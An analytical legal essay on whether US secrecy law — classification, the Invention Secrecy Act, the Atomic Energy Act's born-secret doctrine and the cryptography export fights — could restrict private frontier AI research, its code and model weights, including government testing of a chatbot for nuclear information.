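There is no public evidence that any of these orders concerns frontier AI, and the official table, which FAS maintains, contains only a faint hint that one might. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024. The NSA, which now tests frontier models, sponsored two, after none in the previous four years. Those two could concern AI, codes or something else, and the Navy has its own reasons to be interested in AI. Even an order on an AI method might be fairly mild, since 145 of the new orders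 were of the type meant mainly to prevent unlawful exports.

Secrecy orders on private inventors are also legally vulnerable. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) suggested that inventors might challenge them under the First Amendment as prior restraints on speech, but found no sign that anyone had done so in court. A large AI company would have the money and lawyers to bring such a challenge.

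### The training method under both laws

The table shows how the two laws would apply to the lab's new method.

| What the lab does | Executive Order 13526 | Invention Secrecy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the method with its own money and keeps it as a trade secret | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Finds it with its own money and publishes it without seeking a patent | Does not apply | Does not apply |
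| Finds it with its own money and applies for a patent | Does not apply | An agency can have a secrecy order issued |
| Finds it while working on a classified contract | The agency can classify it | Applies only if someone seeks a patent |
| Sells the finished model to the Pentagon | Does not reach the method | Does not apply |
| Improves it using classified test results | Officials can classify the parts that reveal the results | Applies only if someone seeks a patent |

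If the lab never applies for a patent, takes part in government work or uses classified data, neither law applies to the method, and the lab could post it on the internet. Export controls might restrict what the lab tells foreigners in private, but they don't make the method classified.

Labs also have good commercial reasons not to seek a patent. The patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, and a rival could then use the method inside its own data center, where the inventor would struggle to detect the copying. Keeping the method as a trade secret avoids that problem and, as a side effect, the Invention Secrecy Act.

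A secrecy order would also be less effective in a field where several labs work on the same problems, because the criminal penalty applies only to people who know about the order. If researchers at a second lab discovered the method independently and had never heard of the order, they could publish it without committing that crime.

### What the Espionage Act can do

The Espionage Act of 1917 is older than the modern classification system, and its main provisions protect information "relating to the national defense", whether or not it is classified. In principle, a prosecutor could charge an employee who gave a foreign government an unclassified training method with military uses. The prosecutor would have to prove a guilty state of mind, typically that the employee had reason to believe the information would hurt the United States or help a foreign nation.

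Courts have narrowed the law in ways that would make such a case difficult. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court threw out the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry, because he had compiled them from public sources. Later courts have asked whether the government kept the information closely held. A private lab's method might be closely held by the company but not by the government. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which protects trade secrets, gives prosecutors a better tool against theft by a foreign agent, but it wouldn't stop a lab from publishing its own secrets.

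The Espionage Act also gives officials no procedure for declaring private research secret in advance. A researcher deciding whether to publish would have no marking to check and would not need any agency's permission.

### What could change the answer

A president could rewrite the classification order without Congress. Obama's order replaced the 1995 order and a 2003 amendment to it. A new version could drop the ownership condition or define "control" to include any research that threatens national security. Enforcing it would be harder, because a president can instruct agencies but can't create a new crime for private citizens by executive order. Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a new law, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic or political importance. Deciding what the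 leading AI companies may publish would surely be such a decision.

There is also little sign that anyone is preparing such a change. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president on declassification, focused in 2025 on reducing overclassification and making the system more uniform, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

Contracts would be easier, because the lab would agree to the restrictions. An agency could offer a lab money or computing power on the condition that the government owns the resulting research, which officials could then classify under the existing order. A lab that only rented space for its computers at a federal site would still own its discoveries unless the lease gave the government rights in them.

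The law alone may not explain why frontier AI research is unclassified. The government can already pay for such research and classify the results, but no public record shows it doing so for general training methods. Money may be part of the reason, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars doesn't need a research contract badly enough to let officials decide which of its employees may read its code.

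A new statute could reach labs that refuse. Congress could extend the Invention Secrecy Act to inventions that nobody has tried to patent, or widen the harms it covers. The patent office asked for comments on widening them in 2012, to allow withholding patents that might damage the country's economic security, but its 2025 notice still refers only to national security.

Congress could also give agencies the power to classify AI research wherever it is done. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat that as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. They think courts would strongly protect academic research but might protect commercial research less. The government would have trouble showing that the training method poses an immediate threat, because someone who read about it would still need a great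 many chips, and probably months of work, to produce a dangerous model.

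## Could AI research be born secret, as nuclear weapons research is?

Congress has made one subject secret no matter who discovers it. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954, it created the category of Restricted Data at a time when no other country had an atomic bomb and the public knew little about how one worked. The definition has stayed essentially the same since. Under the U.S. Code, Restricted Data means "all data concerning":

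- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy

Congress defined Restricted Data by subject alone, so unlike ordinary classification, the category doesn't depend on an official's decision or on who owns the information. If a physicist with no government ties works out a new bomb design at home, her notes are Restricted Data. The category excludes only data that officials have declassified or removed from it.

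The Energy Department applies the born-secret doctrine a little less harshly than it sounds. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, allows only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy to rule that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The ruling must be in writing, and the department must announce it in the Federal Register, though the notice need not reveal what the information is. Officials assessing new information must also consider whether experts already know it, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group get a nuclear weapon, and whether the public would benefit from seeing it. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they can't classify it. But the department presumes that new information fitting the definition of Restricted Data is secret until someone has ruled on it, so a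 physicist who published before hearing back would be taking a risk.

### Penalties and prior restraint

The criminal law applies to anyone who has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", so it covers a researcher who discovered the data herself. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who passes the data on with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Until 1969 the penalty could be death. If the person only had "reason to believe" that the data would be used for either purpose, the maximum is ten years in prison or a $50,000 fine. Acquiring the data is also a crime, but only for someone who intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

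Under the U.S. Code, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction before a violation occurs if energy officials conclude that someone is "about to engage" in one.

An injunction against publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts regard as worse than punishment after the fact. In 1931 the Supreme Court suggested that the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, but it left little room for other exceptions. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Six of the nine justices ruled in *New York Times Co. v. United States* that the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against such orders.

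The test that lawyers usually take from the Pentagon Papers case comes from Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the U.S. Supreme Court majority. Stewart thought the government was right about the danger of some of the documents, but he couldn't say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justices Black and Douglas added that the government had no act of Congress to rely on. The government does have a statute to rely on in nuclear cases.

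### The hydrogen bomb article

For decades, publishers mostly complied when the government asked them not to print nuclear information. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and *Scientific American* changed the text and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed. The first real test in court came in 1979, after a magazine refused such a request.

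*The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, had commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to report on the secrecy around nuclear weapons production. Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, studied public sources and wrote an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the managing editor asked the Energy Department to check the article's accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine said it would publish anyway, and the government sued.

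Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Milwaukee, heard the case. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) accepted that some of the information was already public, but he said the article contained concepts he could not find elsewhere. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to ask the right questions and pick out what mattered. Bethe, whose own article the government had once suppressed, supported the government with a sworn statement that the design was not in the public literature.

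Warren worried that a medium-sized country could use the article to avoid blind alleys and get the bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. He distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical documents between three and twenty years old whose publication threatened little more than embarrassment. In Morland's case, the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited disclosing what he had written.

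His central argument rested on what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could repair the harm to free speech if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could undo the nuclear war that might follow if he wrongly let it publish. He issued the injunction, which as far as he knew was the first of its kind in American history.

This argument is too broad, because almost any catastrophe outweighs a delayed article if the judge doesn't have to ask how likely the catastrophe is. By Warren's own account, the harm depended on a foreign government, a large industrial program and a team of talented scientists, so it is hard to see how it was "direct" or "immediate" in Stewart's sense. A judge could apply Warren's reasoning to an AI paper. Warren also wrote that the danger would have justified an injunction without any statute, so a court that followed him could stop publication of AI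 research before Congress passed a law on it.

But no higher court has endorsed his reasoning. In September 1979 a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had independently put together similar information. The government then dropped its case as moot. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit disposed of the appeal in a single word, "dismissed". *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

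Parker (2009) wrote in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion continues to provide precedent for later decisions about classification, but it does so only in a weak sense. A trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts, and this one was never upheld on appeal. It is still an open question whether Congress can constitutionally treat a private person's ideas as born secret, even ideas about the hydrogen bomb.

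### When a model works out a bomb design

General AI research, such as a cheaper training method, falls outside the Atomic Energy Act, even if someone later uses the resulting model to study nuclear weapons. The Energy Department's rules also presume that mathematics and engineering are unclassified, so most machine learning research would probably stay open even if the department had some authority over it.

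A model's output could be born secret even if the research behind the model is not. Suppose a user asks a public chatbot a long series of physics questions, and the model combines published facts to correctly describe a feature of a hydrogen bomb that appears nowhere in the open literature. Read literally, the Atomic Energy Act would make that answer Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the user's screen, because it would be data concerning the design of an atomic weapon.

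If a model's answer contained restricted data, it's unclear who would have created that data. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of a "person" includes individuals, companies, universities and foreign governments, but not software. This doesn't affect the status of the data, because the category doesn't depend on having an author, but it matters a great deal for criminal liability. A model can't be guilty, so a prosecutor would have to charge the user who passed the answer on or the company that ran the model, where nobody may have seen the conversation.

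Zhang and Henderson think a court would very likely hold someone liable for such an output, even if the model had worked only from public sources. They point out that Warren inferred the editors' "reason to believe" largely from the harm the article could do. They also note that AI companies have publicly warned that their models may soon pose nuclear risks, which would make it harder for them to plead ignorance.

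This argument seems too strong. Energy officials had told *The Progressive*, by telephone and then in person, that its article contained Restricted Data and would help foreign nations, so the editors knew exactly which article was in dispute. A company that has issued a general warning about future models knows far less about any particular answer its model gives a customer. Warren was also deciding whether to grant a temporary injunction, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The argument would be much stronger against a company that released a model after officials had shown the company that the model could design a weapon.

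#### Would the weights be secret too?

The criminal provisions cover any document or information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. If a lab accidentally trained a model on a leaked weapons report, and the model could reproduce it, its weights would incorporate the report in a fairly ordinary sense. The case is less clear if the model was not trained on a secret but can work it out. Warren mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Taylor's calculation might have been Restricted Data, but it would be absurd to say that the education he used to make it was Restricted Data too.

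Zhang and Henderson suggest that the answer could depend on how a company releases its model. If anyone can download the weights and retrieve the nuclear information, some or all of the weights might be born secret. If the company keeps the weights and filters the answers, perhaps only the outputs would be. The distinction makes practical sense because a company can't recall a file once people have downloaded it. It is harder to justify under the Act, because a filter affects whether the company communicates a secret to its users but doesn't change the numbers in the file.

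If officials ruled that a model's weights were Restricted Data, the company would presumably have to move the file to secure computers and let only people with clearances handle it. It couldn't delete just the secret part, since nobody can reliably find which numbers in a large model hold a given piece of knowledge. A ruling about a few facts of bomb design could therefore shut down a general product with hundreds of millions of users.

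#### The tester's problem

Testers checking a model for nuclear risk have to try to make it reveal secrets, and a tester who succeeds may have Restricted Data on an ordinary laptop. A tester without a clearance probably can't tell whether the answer is right. Someone with access to the secrets could tell, but the Energy Department forbids such people to confirm the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data that appears in open publications, and the same presumably applies to a chatbot's answers.

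The practical solution has been for the government to do the testing itself, in a setting where everyone present is allowed to read any secret the model reveals. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, had been probing Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous answers since April of that year. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

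The company still needs to learn something from the test. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. They checked the classifier on several hundred invented prompts, because the company didn't want to share its users' conversations and the agency couldn't share its secrets.

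The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. By August 2025 Anthropic was running it on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). During a crisis in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news, and Anthropic needed another system, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, to clear them. The test figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy, because invented prompts tend to be more clearly harmful or harmless than real conversations.

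Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the classifier to catch. This is a good objection to the fear that a model will recite a secret document, but it is less convincing if a model can work out a secret by reasoning. Morland had no secret documents either, and neither did John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified Phillips's work.

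Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises questions under the Atomic Energy Act, and guidance on how to test models against them. They argue that private conversations with the government may be enough for a few large labs, but that smaller developers will eventually build models with the same abilities. They are most concerned about models with downloadable weights and AI systems that can do scientific research on their own.

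The Energy Department has stronger legal powers over nuclear information than any agency has over AI research in general, including the power to seek an injunction against a private company. It still chose a voluntary partnership with Anthropic. That choice is weak evidence that the government has held back elsewhere because officials prefer to work with the labs. Nothing public suggests that Claude revealed a nuclear secret, so the department may have had no reason to go to court.

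### Where would an AI statute draw the line?

To make AI research born secret, Congress would have to define a category that researchers could recognize at the moment of discovery. The nuclear definition largely meets this requirement because it refers to physical things. Few people work with plutonium without knowing it, and physicists can usually tell whether they are designing a bomb.

The thresholds that the government has used for AI don't transfer well to research methods. A threshold based on computing power can identify a large training run, but it can't identify which training methods are important. The researcher in the earlier example might first try her method on a small model that costs a few hundred dollars to train, before anyone could know whether it would work at the frontier. A test of what a model can do, like the NSA's classified cyber threshold, can be run only after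 the lab has built the model. By then dozens of colleagues may know the method, and she may have presented it at a conference.

Congress could instead copy the nuclear wording and restrict "all data concerning" the design and training of advanced models. That law would cover university courses, chip manuals and a large part of modern statistics, and it would be far more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than the Atomic Energy Act. Warren rejected the complaint that the Act was vague, but he was applying the Act to an article about the inside of a hydrogen bomb.

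A decent reply is that the nuclear definition is also far too broad if read literally, since its third part covers the civilian power industry. It works because officials have spent decades removing things from it. The U.S. Code requires them to review Restricted Data continuously and release what they safely can, and Congress told them to encourage the free exchange of scientific ideas. The Energy Department now presumes that general descriptions of how to produce nuclear material are open, while details of the critical steps are secret. An AI agency could similarly leave the general idea of a training method public and restrict the exact settings, data mixtures and engineering that make the method work on a hundred thousand chips. Only a few companies have this knowledge, and most of them already keep it secret.

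The agency would struggle to make these decisions about a field that changes every few months and serves almost every industry. The Energy Department reviews its guides to nuclear secrets at least once every five years, which is tolerable for weapons whose basic design dates from the 1950s. Plutonium has few uses outside weapons, reactors and some specialized equipment, whereas the same training method may improve a model's hacking, translation and medical advice all at once, so the agency could not separate the dangerous research from the rest.

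A narrower statute would be easier to write. Congress could restrict methods for making a model good at a specific dangerous task, such as designing a pathogen, or it could restrict particular outputs, as the Atomic Energy Act may already do for bomb designs. Either approach would probably be easier to defend in court, but it would not cover discoveries that make models more capable in general. People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI would presumably most want to protect those discoveries.

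For those discoveries, the most workable boundary is probably where the research happens. Congress could restrict unpublished training methods developed or tested in data centers above a certain size, and the companies that run those data centers would at least know that the law applied to them. But this would be closer to a license condition than to born secrecy. A graduate student who found the same method on a small university cluster could still publish it unless Congress passed a true born secret law.

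## What happened when the government tried to restrict private cryptography research?

Cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes, is the closest precedent for restricting private AI research. Until the 1970s, the NSA and the military did almost all cryptography research in the United States. Then universities and companies took it up, and for more than twenty years the government tried to limit what they could publish, patent and export. It failed to stop academics from publishing, but it slowed the spread of American encryption products abroad.

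The conflict began in 1976, when two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Internally, the NSA regarded the technique as classified, but it accepted that they had developed it without classified material. The NSA's view therefore had no legal effect on Diffie and Hellman, who had already published the idea.

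### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium with several papers on codes. He warned that presenting them might break the arms export laws, which treated cryptography as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982). The IEEE held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action. However, some graduate students let their faculty advisers present their papers to make sure their universities would back them legally.

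The Senate intelligence committee later found that no NSA official had prompted the letter. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, records that finding and gives a much fuller history of what happened next.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a device for encrypting computer data, and a foundation linked to the university applied for a patent. In April 1978, Davida received a secrecy order that threatened him with two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It didn't explain how the device affected national security, how long the order would last or how he could appeal. Around the same time, the NSA obtained an order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios, invented by Carl Nicolai and his partners.

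Davida told Congress that a university was a poor place to keep a secret. He first heard of the order by telephone, while several students waiting in his office could hear him. His department might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, and the order required him to name the people he had sent it to.

Newspapers across the country picked up the story, and the patent office lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. No judge was involved in either case. In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, Bremer (1978) wrote that the applicants hadn't used the formal procedure for removing Davida's order, and he credited the university's administration with getting it lifted. As of 1980, according to the House Committee on Government Operations, no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, although a military patent board and its predecessor had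 requested more than 41,000 of them.

Admiral Bobby Inman, the director of the NSA, blamed the Davida order on a middle manager who hadn't realized that the material was already in the open literature. Inman made the decision on the Nicolai order himself. His staff disagreed about whether the scrambler was a threat, and an NSA history quoted in Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, records that he chose to "err on the side of national security". He also said that if Davida had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent, a secrecy order would have been out of the question.

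### Inman asks for more power

In October 1978 Inman gave the journal *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director. He said the agency might sometimes want private research classified, but that only the patent and export laws gave the government any power to do this. *Science* reported that he wanted authority like that which the government had over nuclear information. In a speech three months later he called the government's legal resources in this area "sparse" and said he knew of no limits on publishing private cryptographic research inside the United States.

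Inman's two main fears were that foreign governments might learn from American research that their codes were weak and replace them, and that published work might expose the principles behind American code machines. The second fear was serious because codes stay in use for decades. Wallerstein noted that in 1982 the government still had equipment dating from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing codes to last through 2030.

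The powers Inman outlined in his speech were much narrower than the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons. They would cover only a "central core" of critical information. The government would have to prove its case to a court, perhaps a special one that could handle secrets, and compensate anyone who lost money.

In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that the arms export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas developed by private researchers. The department thought that a review system with precise standards and quick access to a judge might survive. Its opinion became public only in February 1980, when a House subcommittee put it on the record. Miles Foy, a Justice Department lawyer, told the subcommittee that if someone had no agreement or special relationship with the government, and no statute or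 extraordinary danger was involved, "the Government may have no remedy at all."

Congress never passed the law Inman wanted. By March 1980 he was telling the subcommittee that the two sides were discussing some form of regulation, but "not necessarily" legislation.

The cryptography case is good evidence that legal barriers can hold back officials who want secrecy. Cryptography was legally a munition, and the head of the responsible agency said publicly that open research threatened national security, so the outcome wasn't due to officials failing to take the danger seriously.

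### Reviewing papers before publication

The NSA had more influence over research that the government paid for. From 1977, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American basic science, sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for review. In the summer of 1980, the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the widely used RSA cipher, and offered to fund the work instead of the NSF. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he worried about what would happen if the agency wanted to classify his results.

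The NSF funded him anyway that December. In return he had to report any results that might need classifying and hold them back for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the same clause and negotiated a milder one.

Meanwhile the American Council on Education, which represents universities, had set up a group of nine to find a compromise. Its members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They considered making authors submit their papers to the NSA and rejected the idea, partly because members without clearances couldn't judge whether secrecy was necessary. In 1981 they settled on a voluntary system, which worked like this:

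1. An author sends a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
2. The agency returns it promptly, with any proposed changes, deletions or delays, and explains them as far as it can.
3. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal can ignore the result.

Davida, a member of the group, cast the only vote against it. He feared that a voluntary system would be a first step toward a compulsory one.

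By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the new system, a sizable number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It objected to two, and resolved both cases with the authors. So few objections suggest that most academic work posed little threat to the NSA, although researchers with the most sensitive results may not have submitted them. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper would get through.

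The arrangement faded without anyone formally ending it. Wallerstein had noted that cryptography was unusually easy to review, because only a few dozen researchers worked on it and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. As the field grew, most authors published without asking the NSA. In 1989 the agency persuaded Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle, but someone gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

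### The directive on fundamental research

Similar arguments were going on in other sciences. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using open American research to build weapons. But in 1982 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that "security through secrecy" would weaken American technology enough to harm national security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

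President Reagan largely accepted that conclusion in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which he issued in September 1985. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. When the federal government funds such research at colleges, universities and laboratories, its products should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security requires control, the government should use classification. Officials are therefore not supposed to create a category of research that is unclassified but that scientists may not discuss.

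The directive has an exception for restrictions in other statutes, which could include the export laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, published soon afterward in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that academics who felt relieved had missed a loophole.

NSDD-189 is apparently still in force. In 2010 the Pentagon told its staff that classification was the "only appropriate mechanism" for controlling fundamental research, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) found that the directive's principles "largely govern federal research policy today". Recent policy has focused on who does the research and who pays them. In January 2026 the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced a ban on fundamental research awards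 to listed Chinese military companies and more checks on foreign influence. It did not announce any limits on publication.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, doesn't mention NSDD-189 in its research security chapter. The chapter relies on a memorandum from Trump's first term that requires researchers to disclose foreign ties, and it praises American research for remaining open. The omission may mean nothing, but a president could revoke NSDD-189 without asking Congress.

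NSDD-189 gives frontier labs little direct protection. It covers federally funded work, and its definition excludes proprietary research, such as a lab's unpublished training methods. It gives much more protection to a university group with a federal grant to study neural networks.

Agencies rarely classify even the research they fund. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, a former White House official for research security explains that nobody at the NSF has the authority to classify research at the Secret or Top Secret level. The NSF has to refer sensitive results to another agency, and he was told that this almost never happens. He also says the government currently can't classify or control information produced outside the federal research system. That is a little too strong, given secrecy orders and export controls, but it shows how someone who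 recently worked on the problem in the White House understood the government's powers.

### The export fight of the 1990s

After the voluntary review faded, the government relied mainly on export controls. Companies could sell strong encryption at home, but they needed a license to send it abroad. Since few companies wanted to maintain two versions of a program, the rules also affected what Americans could buy.

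The NSA denied that the rules did much harm. In written answers to a Houston journalist, published in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), the agency said it approved more than 90 percent of the encryption products referred to it for export. That figure leaves out products that companies weakened before applying or never tried to export. At the time, the NSA was negotiating with software publishers, who had asked the White House for a faster and more predictable process. The publishers got quick approval for products with 40-bit keys, which were short enough to guess. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using a network of university computers.

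The controls worked badly against individuals. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Officials also allowed the export of a textbook containing printed encryption code but not a floppy disk containing the same code, even though a reader abroad could type the code from the book into a computer.

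#### Bernstein

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish them. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition, and its ruling at first appeared to cover the paper too. Bernstein sued in 1995, and the department then said that it had never meant to restrict the paper.

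Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and she later struck down the licensing rules. In May 1999 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the rules were a prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for appeals and allowed no review by a judge. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a way to make a computer do something.

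The majority kept its ruling narrow. It didn't hold that all software is speech, and it left open the status of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

Less than five months after Bernstein's victory, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. Before the rehearing, the Commerce Department, which by then ran the controls, changed its rules. From January 2000, anyone could post publicly available encryption source code online without a license, as long as they notified the government. The case went back to Patel, who dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it had no plans to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

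#### Junger

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to put encryption programs on his website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing encryption code but would need a license to export the electronic version. He lost in the trial court, where the judge saw source code as mostly functional.

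In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, reversed that decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said courts should also consider what the code does, and it chose a test called intermediate scrutiny. Under this test the government can restrict speech for reasons unrelated to its message if the restriction serves an important interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. The government must also show that the harm it wants to prevent is real. The court didn't apply the test to the encryption rules. It sent the case back because the rules had changed, and no court ever decided whether Junger should have won.

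*Junger* is therefore the stronger precedent, though *Bernstein* is remembered as the major victory. But *Junger* binds federal courts only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, where the *Bernstein* opinion is not binding because it was withdrawn.

The government may have given up for commercial reasons as much as legal ones. Online shopping depended on strong encryption, foreign companies were selling it, and American companies were complaining. But the change lasted. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. The Bush administration didn't support him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

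### A paper, the training code and the weights

Suppose the lab with the cheap training method wants to publish a paper on the method, along with its code and the weights of the resulting model. The cryptography cases suggest that the law would protect the paper most, the code less, and the weights least.

The paper has the strongest protection, because banning its publication would be a prior restraint on an idea. Even at the height of the export fight, officials backed away from restricting Bernstein's paper and Junger's printed chapter. The government's best argument would be that the danger was exceptional, as the judge reasoned in the *Progressive* case, but that would be difficult to show for a method with many harmless uses.

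The training code is in the middle. Researchers can read it to learn exactly how the method works, and it is often clearer than the paper. A court that followed *Junger* would treat it as speech but give the government room to regulate what it does. That might include banning people from posting it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court, the Second Circuit, accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

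The government would have to explain what serious harm the training code does. An encryption program works as soon as someone runs it, but training code, like the method itself, is of little use without the chips to run it. Its main value to most readers is therefore what it teaches them, and the First Amendment protects teaching most strongly. This argument for protecting the code is weaker if the likely reader is a foreign lab that already has the chips.

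Weights have the weakest First Amendment protection. No person wrote them, and nobody can read them in the ordinary sense. They resemble the object code whose status the *Bernstein* majority left undecided, though object code at least starts as something a programmer wrote. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argued that people use source code to communicate with one another, while weights only make a machine run. Mark and Scher reached a similar conclusion in 2025.

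There is a reasonable case that the First Amendment protects model weights. Scientists publish weights so that others can check their results, and some researchers study the numbers themselves to learn how a model works. A music file is also unreadable without a machine, and the First Amendment protects music. But a music file carries something that a musician meant people to hear, and it's hard to say what message a developer sends by releasing several hundred billion numbers. I expect weights to get, at most, the kind of protection that *Corley* gave to the DVD program.

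No appeals court has decided the question, and the government has done little to provoke a case. The Commerce Department's short-lived rule on exporting weights exempted published weights, the situation in which a developer would have the best argument.

Classifying frontier AI work would be meant to protect the written research, which the government has the least legal room to restrict. It has the most room to restrict model weights, which export controls can already cover.

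### How good is the analogy?

In both cryptography and frontier AI, private researchers produced something that intelligence agencies wanted for themselves and wanted to keep from foreigners. The NSA was the government's main source of expertise on codes, and it now tests frontier models. Secrecy also had a security downside in both fields. Banks needed good encryption to stop thieves, just as companies now want capable models to find holes in their networks before hackers do.

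The biggest difference between cryptography and frontier AI is cost. Bernstein could write Snuffle by himself, and anyone with a personal computer could run it. Once a cipher was in print, the government could no longer contain it. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centers that only a handful of companies can pay for. Officials who want a lab to wait can call its chief executive, but they could never have called every programmer who had a copy of PGP. Voluntary review of cryptography papers worked while the field was small, and the cost of training may keep the number of frontier developers small for much longer.

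But even with only a few developers, many people know the secrets. Frontier labs employ thousands of people, who change jobs often, whereas cryptography had a few dozen researchers in 1982. A restriction on ideas has to bind all of those employees, while a restriction on models has to bind only a few companies. A company's cooperation may do little to keep an idea secret once one person decides to share a copy, as happened with Merkle's paper.

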